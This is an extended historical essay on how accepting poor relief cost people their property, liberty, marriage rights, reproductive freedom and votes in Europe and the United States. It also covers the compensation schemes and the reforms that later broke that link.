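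In the 1870s the central authorities tried again to restrict outdoor relief, this time pressing guardians to refuse it to widows and old people too, most of whom had kept it after 1834. According to Boyer, the number of people on outdoor relief fell by a third between 1871 and 1876. The number in workhouses did not rise to match, so most of those who lost their weekly payments must have found work, turned to relatives or gone without. The early 1870s were also prosperous, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the campaign caused.

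Boards of guardians differed widely in how often they required paupers to enter the workhouse. In 1893 over 70 percent of paupers in Liverpool, Manchester and Birmingham were in workhouses, whereas most in Leeds and Bradford still got relief at home. Differences in need or honesty between old people in Leeds and Manchester are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Whether a widow kept her home depended a good deal on which board she applied to, even though the workhouse test was supposed to remove the need for officials' judgement.

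### Property and placement in Scandinavia

In Denmark, people who accepted poor relief could lose their belongings. From 1808 the relief authorities had a claim on the property of the people they supported. Officials would list a recipient's furniture and tools, and the owner could no longer freely sell them.

A weaver who took relief during a bad winter might keep his loom at home and go on using it, but he could not sell it to pay for a move to Copenhagen or count on leaving it to his son.

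The rule that let authorities claim paupers' property is easier to defend than the workhouse, because taking a dead pauper's possessions benefited the ratepayers, while inmates' pointless work benefited nobody. Ratepayers could also fairly object to supporting someone who owned valuable things and meant to leave them to relatives. But the rule punished people who had saved before they fell ill, and a claim on a poor person's tools could make it harder for them to get off relief.

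The 1808 date fits poorly with Andersen and colleagues' theory that voters created these penalties to lower their taxes, because Denmark was then an absolute monarchy and would not have an elected parliament for another four decades. England's first workhouse test dates from 1723, when few people could vote. Propertied voters did not invent such rules, though they may have kept them or made them harsher.

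Swedish municipalities could decide where and with whom a poor person lived. *From poor relief to universal rights* (Edebalk, 2009) describes "auctioning out", in which a municipality placed an old person with whoever asked for the least money to look after them, often another poor household. Other old people had to move from farm to farm. Recipients had no right of appeal until the 1918 reform, which also banned both practices and ended the boards' guardianship over adults.

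### Detention in Switzerland until 1981

In Switzerland, local authorities could lock people up without accusing them of a crime, and often without a court hearing. Cantonal laws, some of them poor-relief laws, allowed "administrative detention" for people whom officials considered work-shy, dissolute or alcoholic. An unmarried mother or a man who kept losing jobs could spend months or years in a labour institution, sometimes in the same building as convicted prisoners.

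Poor people were particularly exposed to detention because asking for help brought them to the attention of officials who could detain them, though not everyone detained was on relief. Municipalities also had money at stake because they had to support their own poor. An independent commission appointed by the government in 2014 estimated that the authorities detained at least 60,000 people in this way during the twentieth century.

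Unlike an English pauper, who could refuse the workhouse, a Swiss detainee had no choice, so detention could not work as a self-acting test. It depended entirely on officials' opinions of how people lived, which was the kind of judgement the English commissioners had wanted to avoid. Fear of detention could deter people from seeking help. Some welfare recipients were also forcibly sterilized.

Swiss men had been voting in national elections since 1848, and women gained the national vote in 1971, but the detention laws remained in force for another decade. Most voters had little reason to fear them. Pressure for reform came from abroad as well as from Swiss critics. When Switzerland joined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974, it had to enter a reservation because its detention laws conflicted with the right to liberty. Parliament then changed the civil code, and from 1981 detention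 without criminal charges was allowed only on narrower grounds and with access to a court.

Switzerland's justice minister, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, apologised to former detainees in 2010. Her successor, Simonetta Sommaruga, apologised in 2013 to everyone harmed by compulsory welfare measures, including people whom the authorities had taken from their parents as children and sent to work on farms. After a citizens' initiative demanded compensation, parliament passed a law in 2016 that gave each recognised victim 25,000 francs. Victims originally had until March 2018 to apply, but some were too ashamed or too distrustful of the authorities to do so, and parliament removed the deadline in 2020.

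## Control of marriage and childbearing

English workhouses kept most husbands and wives apart. In Denmark from 1824, anyone who was on poor relief, or who had received it as an adult and not repaid it, could marry only with the consent of the poor-relief board in the man's home parish. In the twentieth century, officials in several countries also gained power over whether poor people could have children.

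### Permission to marry

Jensen (2003), in *Fra selvfølge til symbol*, traces the Danish rule to a debate about "reckless marriages" between young people with no money. In 1817 the central government asked local officials and clergy how to stop the number of poor people from growing, and received 164 replies. Most respondents favoured some limit on marriage, such as requiring a couple to have a home and a trade. A minority warned that local boards would apply any such rule arbitrarily.

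Andreas Aagesen, Denmark's judge advocate general, apparently devised the rule that became law. In 1823 he proposed adding it to a nearly finished ordinance on the duties of clergymen at weddings. Most of his colleagues had read the ordinance but heard only an oral summary of his addition, which Jensen suspects was a deliberate way of avoiding an argument. In the final text, unrepaid relief was one of a dozen things for a clergyman to check, along with the couple's ages and whether they had had smallpox or been vaccinated against it.

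Aagesen's reasons were mainly financial. A husband had to support his wife and children, so if a man could not support himself, the parish would probably end up supporting all of them. Aagesen was less sure about women, because a woman on relief who married a man with some money would cost the parish less. But he had heard of penniless men who married women on relief and then applied for help for the whole family. He wanted the restriction to cover people who had repaid their relief, but the final version left them free to marry.

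Jensen thinks Aagesen had probably read Thomas Malthus, the English economist who warned that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Malthus himself opposed marriage bans. He wanted poor people to delay marriage voluntarily and thought it unjust for the state to force them.

A case from 1834 shows how the rule worked. Kirstine Hansdatter, a 38-year-old widow with three children, wanted to marry Knud Andersen, a 45-year-old farmhand. Her parish, Espe-Vantinge, had been giving her flour, malt, bacon and a little money. Its board supported the marriage and offered to write off what she owed and to pay for any relief the family needed within three years. But Andersen's home parish, Brahetrolleborg, would be responsible for the family after the wedding, and its board insisted that she repay the relief first.

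Suppose the widow and her children cost Espe-Vantinge 20 dollars a year, and there was a one in four chance that they would still need this much after the wedding. The marriage would cut the expected cost of relief from 20 dollars a year to 5. But Brahetrolleborg, which had been paying nothing, would expect to pay that 5 dollars, so its board had a reason to refuse a marriage that saved money overall.

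The government in Copenhagen ruled that Espe-Vantinge could not clear the debt by forgiving it, since the parish would be getting rid of its paupers at another parish's expense. The government did accept the three-year guarantee, and the couple married in January 1835. Five years later they were living in a cottage in her village, where Andersen and one of her sons worked as day labourers.

Jensen found 50 cases in the records of four parishes from 1824 to 1857. In 35 of them, only the bride had received relief. Boards often wrote off the debts of unmarried mothers if the new husband would support the child, but widowers always had to repay. All but one of the couples got permission, but this may understate the rule's effect. Couples appear in these records only if they got as far as arranging the wedding with a clergyman, and people who knew they could not repay may never have asked.

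Contemporaries disagreed about whether relief encouraged poor people to marry young. Senior's *Statement of the Provision for the Poor* (1835), a survey by one of the economists behind the English reform of 1834, includes reports from Denmark. Peter Browne, a British diplomat there, blamed relief for "early and thoughtless marriages". The consul at Elsinore disagreed and worried more about births outside marriage, which he put at one in ten. Another informant complained that the government had been unwilling to restrain marriages between poor people, although the ordinance was by then about ten years old. He may have noticed how little it covered, since a labourer who had never claimed relief could marry however poor he was.

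Several German states had broader restrictions. In Württemberg between about 1850 and 1871, a man had to be 25 and show that he could support a family in order to marry. Jensen cites Klaus-Jürgen Matz's finding that the rules affected about 6 percent of marriages. Where officials refused more couples, more children were born outside marriage, and spending on relief rose over the period. The demographer John Knodel reached a similar conclusion in *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* (1967). The laws reduced marriage, but births outside marriage fell as states repealed them, so the laws probably did much less to reduce the number of children. An unmarried mother was also more likely to need relief than a married one, which defeated the laws' purpose.

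A Swedish committee considered a marriage ban in 1837 but rejected it, partly because it feared more illegitimate births and infanticide. It also thought the right to marry should not depend on money. Norwegian commissions twice proposed a narrower version of the Danish rule, for men on permanent relief, but it never became law.

Like the claim on paupers' belongings, the marriage rule dates from Denmark's absolute monarchy, so it fits the theory of Andersen and colleagues equally badly. The elected parliament relaxed the rule in 1857, limiting it to men who had taken relief in the previous five years. A 1922 law limited it to people on permanent relief. From 1933 a municipality had to take the initiative to stop a marriage, and the rule mainly targeted alcoholics, vagrants and people whom officials considered work-shy or neglectful of their families. The 1961 reform that ended the last voting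 bans also abolished the marriage rule.

### From unpaid relief to bad heredity

Aagesen worried that poor parents would have children they could not feed. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, added the claim that the inability to earn a living was often inherited. If so, a marriage ban was too weak, because paupers who repaid their debt and people who never married could still pass on the supposed defect.

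The public cost was part of this argument from early on. In *The Jukes* (1877), the American researcher Richard Dugdale followed a New York family through several generations and estimated that its crime, disease and poverty had cost the public about $1.3 million in 75 years. Dugdale thought that better surroundings could have changed much of this. Many later eugenicists ignored this view and cited the family as proof of bad heredity.

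Marriage laws also began to include health requirements. Under a new Norwegian law, some couples might have to show that they had not been insane. A New Zealand report of 1919, headed *Norway*, described the law as falling short of the eugenic ideal but as a great step towards it.

In a 1920 book on the future of public assistance, the Danish Social Democrat K. K. Steincke criticised the older marriage rule for relief recipients as unreasonable, partly because nobody had an objective test of who was on permanent relief. In the same book he supported the newer approach, eugenics. He argued that society should treat people he considered inferior with every care and in return forbid them only to have children. Denmark passed a sterilization law in 1929. As minister for social affairs, Steincke was responsible for the 1933 reform, which greatly improved many Danes' rights to support.

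Steincke described this as an exchange, but the people concerned could not refuse it. Unlike supporters of less eligibility, he wanted support to be generous. This gave taxpayers a new reason to care who had children, because they would pay more for each person who needed support.

### *Buck v. Bell*

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of the cost argument in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Carrie Buck was 17 when her foster parents had her committed to Virginia's Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded. She was pregnant and later said that one of their relatives had raped her. "Feeble-minded" was a loose term for low intelligence, and officials often applied it to poor women who had children outside marriage. Buck's mother was already in the colony. At the trial, a social worker testified that Buck's baby, then a few months old, did not look quite normal.

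A 1924 Virginia law let the heads of state institutions have inmates sterilized with a board's approval. Lawmakers reasoned that the state was supporting many people who would be a danger if released, but could safely leave and support themselves if they could not have children. The colony chose Buck to test the law. Her own lawyer had served on the colony's board and barely challenged its evidence.

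The court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the state could ask its best citizens to die in war, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He thought society need not wait for their children to commit crimes or starve, and that the power to require vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilization. Buck's side objected that the law treated inmates differently from similar people outside institutions. Holmes replied that sterilizing and releasing inmates would make room for others, so the law would eventually reach more of them.

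Holmes's comparison with vaccination is weak, because a vaccination does not take away a basic human capacity. His cost argument depended on heredity. If Buck's children were no likelier than anyone else's to need public support, the state would save money by releasing her but gain nothing by sterilizing her first. The evidence about her family was very poor, and her daughter later made her school's honour roll. The cost argument also has no obvious limit, since old people and injured workers cost the public money too.

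Doctors sterilized Buck in October 1927, and the colony then released her. Nobody had offered her a choice between the operation and staying, and she was not at risk of losing any benefit. Her supposed dependency was a reason for the operation, not a way to get her to agree to it.

In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the court struck down a law for sterilizing certain repeat offenders and described having children as a basic right. It has never expressly overruled *Buck*. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

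### How a North Carolina case worked

North Carolina's sterilization programme was unusual because it gave welfare officials a leading role. Under the state's 1929 law, the head of a public institution could order an inmate's sterilization. For people outside institutions, a relative or guardian had to petition the county. According to NCpedia, each order needed approval from the state's welfare commissioner, its chief health official and the chief doctors of two institutions.

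Doctors sterilized few people under this law. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)* counts 49 authorized operations in four years. In 1933 the state's Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave people no right to notice or a hearing. The legislature quickly passed a new law with both, and created a five-member Eugenics Board, which included the state's welfare commissioner, to hear the cases.

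The new law also changed who could start a case. *In re House* (McGee, 2016) quotes its text as amended in 1935. Relatives and guardians could still ask for an operation, and so could the county superintendent of public welfare, who acted as "prosecutor" for anyone living outside an institution. The superintendent had to start a case if he thought an operation would be good for the person or the public, or that the person's children were likely to have a serious disease or deficiency. North Carolina was the only state that required public officials to petition.

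In the 1950s, a superintendent who decided that a 19-year-old mother on welfare was feeble-minded could petition the board in Raleigh to have her sterilized. His petition would set out the facts as he saw them and include a statement of her physical and mental condition, sworn to by at least one doctor who knew the case. She would receive a copy and a hearing date. The board could reject the petition, or approve the operation if it thought this would benefit her or the public. Much of the board's information about her would come from the superintendent who wanted the operation.

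After the hearing, the operation could go ahead with written consent from the woman, her next of kin or her legal guardian. If she refused and her mother signed, the board's files would still record a valid consent. North Carolina History Project's *Eugenics Board* reports that people who had not agreed could appeal, and that the board spent ten to fifteen minutes hearing a case. It describes the search for consent as more of an obstacle to get past than a real attempt to inform anyone.

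The board approved 231 of 236 petitions from 1933 to 1935, according to board figures cited in The Faculty Lounge's *The Administrative Law of Sterilization* (2012). Only one person appealed, and the court sided with the board. Some of the other 230 may have wanted the operation, but an approval rate of 98 percent suggests the hearing gave little protection to those who did not.

Giving superintendents this power mattered for people on welfare because the same county office handled their benefits. A mother might reasonably fear that refusing the superintendent would affect her next payment, even if he never mentioned it. The law also let officials reach people living at home who would never have come to an institution's attention.

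### Race, sex and the welfare rolls

North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, roughly 85 percent of them women. Most states cut back on sterilization after the Second World War, when eugenics had become associated with Nazi Germany, but North Carolina performed most of its operations after the war.

Almost four-fifths of the people sterilized in North Carolina between 1929 and 1940 were white, according to the North Carolina History Project. The Black share grew from the 1950s and became the majority in the 1960s, although Black people were only about a quarter of the state's population. NCpedia says sterilizations of minorities increased when welfare benefits became available to them. This may be because officials wanted to save money on benefits, or because applying for welfare brought more Black families into contact with officials who could file sterilization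 petitions. Racism could have contributed in either case.

Price and Darity (2010), in *The economics of race and eugenic sterilization in North Carolina*, studied county figures for 1958 to 1968 and found that the Black share of a county's population helped explain how many sterilizations took place there, while the shares of other groups did not. They also discuss Irving Fisher, a leading American economist of the early twentieth century, who argued for eugenics partly by claiming that supposedly inferior groups held back economic growth.

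Price, Darity and Sharpe (2020) looked more directly at dependency in *Did North Carolina Economically Breed-Out Blacks During its Historical Eugenic Sterilization Campaign?*, using data on 2,163 sterilizations from the same years. They compared the number in each county with the size of its "surplus population", meaning people outside the labour force, who often needed public help. The Miami Herald reports that sterilization rates rose with the size of this population only where it was Black.

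If officials had cared only about the cost of dependency, counties with more white people out of work should also have had more sterilisations. The finding therefore suggests that race and cost together influenced officials' decisions. But the paper compares counties, so it cannot show that a particular woman's benefits led to her operation. People outside the labour force also include students and housewives, many of whom received nothing from the state. A stronger test would match the board's petitions to individual welfare records and compare women on benefits with equally poor women who had never applied.

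Nial Ruth Cox's case shows how a threat to benefits could lie behind an official consent to sterilization. Cox was a Black teenager with a baby when a doctor sterilized her in Plymouth, North Carolina, in February 1965. When her lawsuit reached a federal appeals court, Judge Winter noted that the operation took place under the state's eugenics law. Time's *Sterilized* reports that her mother, who was supporting ten children on welfare, agreed after someone persuaded her that the effects would be temporary. Cox also said that officials had threatened to stop the family's welfare payments. If she was right, the board's file recorded her mother's consent but omitted the threat that led to it.

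### Consent at a price in Sweden and elsewhere

Sweden's law of 1934 allowed doctors to sterilize people without their consent if mental illness or "feeble-mindedness" made them legally unable to give it. The grounds were that they could not look after children or would probably pass on their condition. A second law, in 1941, covered people who could legally consent, and required their consent. It also added an "asocial way of life" as a ground.

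Between 1935 and 1975 Swedish doctors sterilized about 63,000 people under these laws, more than 90 percent of them women. The total includes many women, especially in the later years, who wanted to be sterilized because they already had several children or because another pregnancy would be dangerous.

Officials could make a woman's release from an institution conditional on her consent to sterilization. Others had to agree to the operation to get an abortion, permission to marry or certain benefits. A woman who had spent years in an institution could hardly refuse freely, although her signature made the operation voluntary on paper. The offer of discharge closely resembled the workhouse bargain in reverse, since she had to give up her right to have children to regain her liberty.

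In Communist Czechoslovakia, social workers offered cash to Romani women who agreed to sterilization, and some women said the workers had threatened to stop their benefits or take away their children. A family with no other way to get through the month may find it hard to tell an offer of cash from a threat.

India used such conditions on a far larger scale during its state of emergency from 1975 to 1977. Some local authorities required proof of sterilization before providing benefits such as housing plots, loans or public services. Doctors performed more than eight million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, mostly on men. Voters then voted out the government, whose heaviest losses were in the northern states where the campaign had been harshest. The defeat had other causes too, but the many poor Indians who faced this pressure could still vote.

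### *Relf v. Weinberger* and threats to benefits

The best American evidence of threats to withdraw benefits comes from ordinary hospitals and clinics in the early 1970s, and most of it does not involve eugenics boards. It came to light because of two sisters in Montgomery, Alabama, although their own case involved deception.

In June 1973, a federally funded family planning clinic arranged the sterilization of Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother could not read and, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Sterilization Abuse*, signed an X on a form believing her daughters would get birth control injections. Staff also tried to take a third sister, Katie, who locked herself in her room.

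The centre sued on the family's behalf. Gerhard Gesell, a federal judge in Washington, heard the case together with one brought by the 125,000-member National Welfare Rights Organization. In *Relf v. Weinberger*, Gesell (1974) found undisputed evidence that doctors or programme staff had pressured "an indefinite number of poor people" into sterilization by threatening to withdraw federally supported benefits. The most frequent targets seemed to be women whose childbirth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. One doctor refused to treat such a patient, Mrs Waters, unless she agreed to have her tubes tied after the birth.

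Gesell also cited an estimate that federally funded programmes sterilized 100,000 to 150,000 low-income people a year. The figure covers every such operation, including those that patients had asked for, although accounts of the case sometimes imply that all of these people were victims. Gesell did not estimate how many had faced threats. Sterilization was common at the time, and more than 16 percent of American married couples aged 20 to 39 had chosen or undergone it.

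Individual threats were hard to prove. In *Walker v. Pierce* (1977), Virgil Walker, a South Carolina woman on welfare and Medicaid who was expecting her fourth child, testified that her doctor threatened to have her assistance stopped unless she agreed to sterilization. She had already refused twice. The doctor and the other defendants denied her account. The appeals court did not clearly reject it, but ruled for the doctor mainly because it considered him a private physician who had not acted for the state.

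Congress had already prohibited what Gesell described by requiring that family planning be voluntary and not a condition of any other help from the same programme. In February 1974 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare also issued rules requiring a signed form telling patients they could change their minds without losing benefits.

Gesell thought that telling a patient on the consent form that she could withdraw without penalty was not enough. If a doctor had told a pregnant woman that she would lose Medicaid unless she agreed to the operation, she might sign and then not read or believe the assurance on the form. Gesell therefore ordered staff to tell patients, before asking for consent, that they could not lose any federal benefits by refusing. The same statement had to appear prominently at the top of the form.

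He also barred the use of federal family planning money for the sterilization of minors and of adults who were legally unable to consent. In his view, a relative's signature, which North Carolina's board had accepted for decades, could not make such an operation voluntary.

Gesell based his ruling on the wording of the statutes and did not decide whether Congress could pay for involuntary sterilization. He referred to "irresponsible reproduction" that filled tax-supported institutions, and said it was for Congress to decide what to do about it. His ruling protected patients from officials who exceeded their powers, but it would not have stopped Congress from expanding those powers.

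The department appealed, and an appeals court issued its decision in *Relf v. Weinberger* (1977) in September of that year. The department published much stricter rules in 1978. Patients had to be at least 21 and mentally competent, and normally had to wait 30 days between signing the consent form and having the operation. Staff could not take consent from a woman who was in labour or seeking an abortion, and could not use federal money to sterilize people in institutions. The form still had to make clear that refusal would not affect benefits.

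These rules largely remain in place for Medicaid. A woman who wants the operation straight after giving birth may not get it because she signed the form too late or the hospital cannot find it. The federal waiting period does not apply to women with private insurance. Many doctors now want to shorten or abolish it, while others worry that poor women, and especially women of colour, could again come under pressure. The warning about benefits is much easier to defend because it does not delay the operation.

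### Compensation

Governments began to compensate people for forced sterilization in the late twentieth century, usually decades after the operations.

| Place | Law passed | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1999 | 175,000 kronor |
| North Carolina | 2013 | About $45,000, from a fund of $10 million |
| Virginia | 2015 | $25,000 |
| California | 2021 | About $35,000 |
| Czech Republic | 2021 | 300,000 crowns |
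| Japan | 2024 | 15 million yen |

The schemes differed in what they accepted as coercion. Sweden's covered people who had signed an application under certain kinds of pressure, including those who had to agree before they could leave an institution. North Carolina paid only people whom the state had sterilized involuntarily "under the authority of the Eugenics Board".

That wording was a problem for a woman the court called Ms. House. She testified that in 1974 a county social worker had beaten her against a wall and told her that she would lose her two daughters unless she had an abortion and was sterilized. The doctor refused to operate in those circumstances, but she returned the next day and had both procedures. The state commission that handled claims found that the sterilization had been involuntary. However, McGee found no petition, hearing or order in the record. He read the law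 as requiring proof that the board had authorized the operation, so the officials' failure to follow the legal procedure made it harder for her to claim.

The North Carolina scheme was also poorly suited to women like Mrs Waters, whose doctors, without going through any board, had threatened them with the loss of care or benefits. Congress has not set up a national compensation scheme for them.

Doctors in Japan sterilized about 25,000 people under a eugenics law in force from 1948 to 1996. The country's Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in 2024, and a compensation scheme took effect in January 2025. In 2025 Denmark apologised to Greenlandic women and girls whom doctors had fitted with contraceptive coils without their consent, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. It agreed to pay 300,000 kroner to each eligible woman, with applications opening in April 2026. Neither case mainly involved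 threats to withdraw benefits.

A woman whom the state had sterilized partly to save money could lose her benefits by accepting its compensation. Many survivors were old and poor, and people on Medicaid or another means-tested programme may lose it if their savings rise above a limit. In 2016 Congress passed a law to exclude state compensation for eugenic sterilization when officials decide who qualifies for federal benefits.

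## How the link between relief and lost rights was cut

Denmark's 1849 constitution denied the vote to people who had received poor relief and not repaid it. The country was then at war over Schleswig and Holstein, and some of the families who needed help were soldiers' families, so parliament let them receive it without the usual penalties, as Jensen (2023) recounts in *Socialreformen 1933 i Hørsholm*. When food prices rose sharply a few years later, members of parliament feared what hungry workers might do in a hard winter and readily agreed to another temporary exception.

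Exemptions like these were the first way of breaking the link between relief and lost rights. Pressure from organised workers, outright repeal, and constitutional and treaty rights came later. All of these methods left some people unprotected.

### Exempting one group at a time

In 1856 the Danish parliament made the exception permanent. People could now get help from special funds without losing their rights if illness, unemployment or an accident had put them in temporary difficulty and they were making an effort to cope. This last condition made an applicant's rights depend on what the people handing out the money thought of his character.

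The Danish poor law of 1891 went further and exempted particular kinds of help. According to danmarkshistorien.dk's *Fattighjælp og tab af rettigheder 1849-1933*, people no longer lost rights when the municipality paid for a doctor, a midwife or a funeral. The law also exempted the families of soldiers and drowned sailors, some chronically ill people, and members of sickness funds whose benefits had run out. A separate law of the same year offered support from the age of 60 with no loss of rights. Applicants qualified only if they had gone ten years without poor relief, had not caused their own poverty and had not committed a dishonourable crime.

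Britain started with medical care. Higginbotham notes that workhouse infirmaries had been treating more people who did not otherwise belong in a workhouse since the 1870s. The Reform Act of 1884 then gave the vote to most farm labourers, many of whom relied on the parish doctor. In August 1885, about three months before the first general election under the new rules, Parliament passed the Medical Relief Disqualification Removal Act. People who had received only medical or surgical help, for themselves or their families, could now vote in parliamentary and municipal elections.

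The Act covered only medical relief. If a ploughman broke his leg, he could still vote in parliamentary elections if the parish paid for his doctor, but not if it also gave his family three shillings a week while he was in bed. Parliament also kept people on medical relief from voting for the guardians, who ran the poor law and hired the doctors who treated them.

Britain made another exception in 1900, during the South African War, when Parliament protected reservists and volunteers whose wives or children had received poor relief while they were away. After that, Parliament commonly wrote a protection into each new scheme. The acts that set up work schemes for the unemployed in 1905 and school meals in 1906 both provided that nobody would lose the vote by using these services.

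The Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 contained a similar promise. It paid poor people over 70 up to five shillings a week, from national taxes and outside the poor law. But until the end of 1910 it excluded most people who had received poor relief since the start of 1908, and it let officials refuse anyone who had habitually failed to work.

Under the National Insurance Act of 1911, a working man paid fourpence a week for health insurance, his employer threepence and the state twopence. He could then claim ten shillings a week when he was ill, for up to 26 weeks. If the shoemaker who broke his wrist in 1839 had been an insured employee in 1913, he would have received more than three times as much as the parish gave him and kept his vote. Because he had paid in, nobody could easily say he was living on his neighbours' money.

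People who had not paid into insurance, such as a deserted wife or an old man who had never held a steady job, got little from it and still had to go to the guardians. Jensen describes a system in Denmark that also had tiers, with old-age support or sickness insurance in the first, temporary help from municipal "help funds" set up in 1907 in the second, and poor relief in the third. All local voters elected the boards of the help funds, but servants and people on poor relief could not take part.

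Exemptions were politically easy because each one helped people who already had public sympathy, but they also made it harder to help everyone else. Suppose that 100 people in a town lose the vote over relief, of whom 40 are old, 30 are ill, 20 are out of work for the winter and 10 are heavy drinkers or vagrants. A campaign for all 100 can put a widow of 75 on its posters. Once parliament has exempted the first 90, the other ten have few supporters and almost no influence on elections. The small amount of money then at stake might make the last ban easier to repeal, but in Denmark repeal still took another 28 years.

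### Organised workers and organised claimants

Paupers found it hard to organise because in many countries they could not vote, and they depended on the officials they would have had to oppose. Piven and Cloward, in *The unemployed workers' movement*, argue that American relief made poor people so ashamed and afraid that they put up with it. Applicants usually had to swear a "pauper's oath", according to GG Archives' *Relief Prior To The WPA*, which reproduces an official history of American relief.

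Workers who feared they might one day need relief were in a stronger position, and in Scandinavia and Iceland their parties and unions did much of the campaigning. But they tended to campaign for people like themselves. *The Politics, Practices, and Emotions of Suffrage Exclusion in Iceland, 1915-1934* describes how the Icelandic labour movement fought for the "deserving poor".

Steincke drew a similar line in Denmark. In 1920 he listed people he thought should still lose the vote, including vagrants, alcoholics, fathers who neglected their families, and people who had obtained help by fraud or wasted it. He also included people on permanent support, unless they needed it because of illness, disability or too many dependants. He would even have let municipal councils take the vote from people outside these categories. He wanted to free most claimants from the old penalties, and he seems to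 have thought that voters would accept this more readily if the penalties remained for people they disapproved of.

In Britain, claimants gained more direct influence after 1918, when they could vote for the guardians who set the level of relief. In the poor London borough of Poplar, Labour councillors had to raise large sums for relief from badly off ratepayers. In 1921 thirty councillors went to prison for withholding Poplar's payments to London-wide authorities. They won a change in the law that made richer boroughs share the cost of relief.

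Some Labour boards then paid more than the government thought proper. As Mill had feared, recipients were helping to elect the people who decided how much they got. In 1926 Parliament gave the health minister the power to replace elected guardians with appointees, which he soon used in three unions. Claimants there kept the vote, but for the time being it no longer influenced relief.

### New Deal relief and the pauper clauses

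The Depression put millions of Americans on relief while fourteen states still had pauper clauses. Opponents of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's recovery programme, therefore needed no new law to try to take the vote from people on federal relief. They only had to persuade officials or courts that these people were paupers. McCormick reported that New Jersey's legislature considered using its clause this way.

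The hardest case was the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which Roosevelt set up in 1935 to give jobs to the unemployed. It employed more than three million people at its peak in 1938. A WPA bricklayer usually had to prove he was in need to get the job, and his pay was deliberately set below what private employers paid. In these respects he resembled a pauper doing parish work. But he built schools and hospitals, received a wage and could quit at any time.

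*Citizens and Paupers*, by the sociologist Chad Alan Goldberg, treats the conflict that followed as one of several American struggles over whether people on public support were full citizens. Goldberg (2008) argues in *T. H. Marshall meets Pierre Bourdieu* that such struggles begin when a new programme treats its clients in contradictory ways and its officials have ties to movements that care about the clients' rights. The outcome then depends on how the programme works and how far it becomes entangled in racial politics.

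WPA employees insisted that they were workers. According to *Who Built America*, they formed unions, demanded higher pay and lobbied Congress when it began to cut the programme. The largest organisation, the Workers Alliance of America, included both WPA workers and unemployed people. In Minneapolis, a section of the Teamsters union also admitted people on ordinary relief.

Attempts to disfranchise people on New Deal relief mostly failed, probably for several reasons. The legal case for disfranchising WPA workers was weak, since Massachusetts's highest court had long defined a pauper as someone whose labour belonged to the town. The federal government was paying most of the bill and had no interest in seeing its workers punished. A ban was also politically dangerous because many voters had a brother or neighbour on the WPA. In much of the South, poll taxes and literacy tests already kept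 poor people from voting, so politicians there had less use for a pauper clause.

It is hard to say which reason mattered most. The first, that WPA workers were not paupers, protected only people with WPA jobs. A disabled man on county relief, for example, could not claim that he was not a pauper.

People who kept the right to vote could still be pressured through relief. *Roosevelt's Efforts to Control Corruption during the New Deal* reports that local political machines were often accused of choosing relief recipients by party or of making them vote for the machine's candidates. After a scandal over the use of the WPA in Kentucky's 1938 Senate primary, Congress passed the Hatch Act of 1939, which made it a crime to deprive someone of federally funded relief or relief work because of their politics, or to threaten to do so.

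But in 1940 Congress itself barred foreigners, Communists and members of the pro-Nazi German American Bund from WPA jobs. National lawmakers could still exclude a worker because of the organisation he belonged to, even though local bosses could no longer legally punish him for supporting the wrong candidate.

### What each repeal needed

Britain repealed its voting ban in 1918 as part of a much larger reform that gave the vote to nearly all men and to most women over 30. A cross-party conference had prepared the reform during the First World War, and a coalition government carried it through. After millions of men had served in the army, few politicians wanted to argue that some of them should lose the vote because a parish had once helped their families.

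The Representation of the People Act provided that nobody would lose a parliamentary or local vote because they, or someone they had to maintain, had received poor relief. Long-term workhouse inmates could still be left without a vote, because voters had to register where they lived and the Act did not count a workhouse as a residence. An old man who had given up his lodgings years earlier might have nowhere to register. Although the Act stopped treating paupers as unworthy of the vote, it punished most conscientious objectors by taking away theirs for five years after the war.

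Norway narrowed its ban in steps from 1902 and abolished it in 1919, 21 years after adopting it.

Denmark's 1933 reform depended on a deal with the Liberals, a party with strong support among farmers. The Social Democrats and their partners, the Social Liberals, had 76 of the 149 seats in the lower house but only 34 of 76 in the upper house, so they needed the Liberals' 27 seats there. On 30 January 1933, in the prime minister's flat in Copenhagen, the three parties agreed to devalue the currency and increase aid to farmers, and the Liberals dropped their objections to social reform. The state also took over a larger share of the cost of relief, which municipalities had mostly paid themselves.

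The most important legal change was to the default. Before 1933, people who received public help lost their rights unless a law made an exception, but afterwards they kept them unless a law said otherwise. This mattered most when a clerk could not decide how to classify a payment, because the doubt now counted in the recipient's favour rather than against them.

Historians disagree about how new the reform was, because much of it combined earlier laws. But Jensen, citing the political scientist Jacob Christensen, reports a dramatic fall in the share of recipients who lost the vote. Historians know much less about how local officials treated people who asked for help. Archives have kept only about a fifth of the personal files from after 1933, and municipalities applied the law in quite different ways.

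Some Danes still lost their rights. According to Folketingstidende, the minister introducing a bill to relax the rules in the 1957–58 session told parliament that two kinds of case remained. In the first, which included heavy drinkers, officials presumed that people had caused their own need. In the second, officials regarded people as being under permanent public care, and a person could lose rights simply by needing a certain kind of help for long enough.

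By then the ban was hard to defend, since even a man who stole from a municipality kept his vote, as one member of parliament pointed out (Folketingstidende). The Social Democratic government had proposed a reform in the 1953–54 session. The more modest 1957–58 bill would have removed the penalties for receiving certain sickness benefits and long-term help, on the grounds that they often hit people disproportionately hard. One speaker said that the remaining rules would have to go one day, but that there was not yet enough support in parliament (Folketingstidende).

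The Danish parliament abolished poor relief in 1961. According to the textbook *Fra fattighjælp til velfærdsstat*, the new law established the principle that people must not lose other civil rights because they receive social benefits. But because the constitution leaves the matter to ordinary legislation, a simple majority could in theory bring back a ban, though Denmark's treaty obligations would make this difficult.

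Iceland needed a constitutional amendment to end its debt rule, and passed one in 1934. It gave the vote to most, but not all, people on relief. The same package also lowered the voting age to 21 and changed how parliamentary seats were allocated, so parties could support it for reasons unrelated to paupers.

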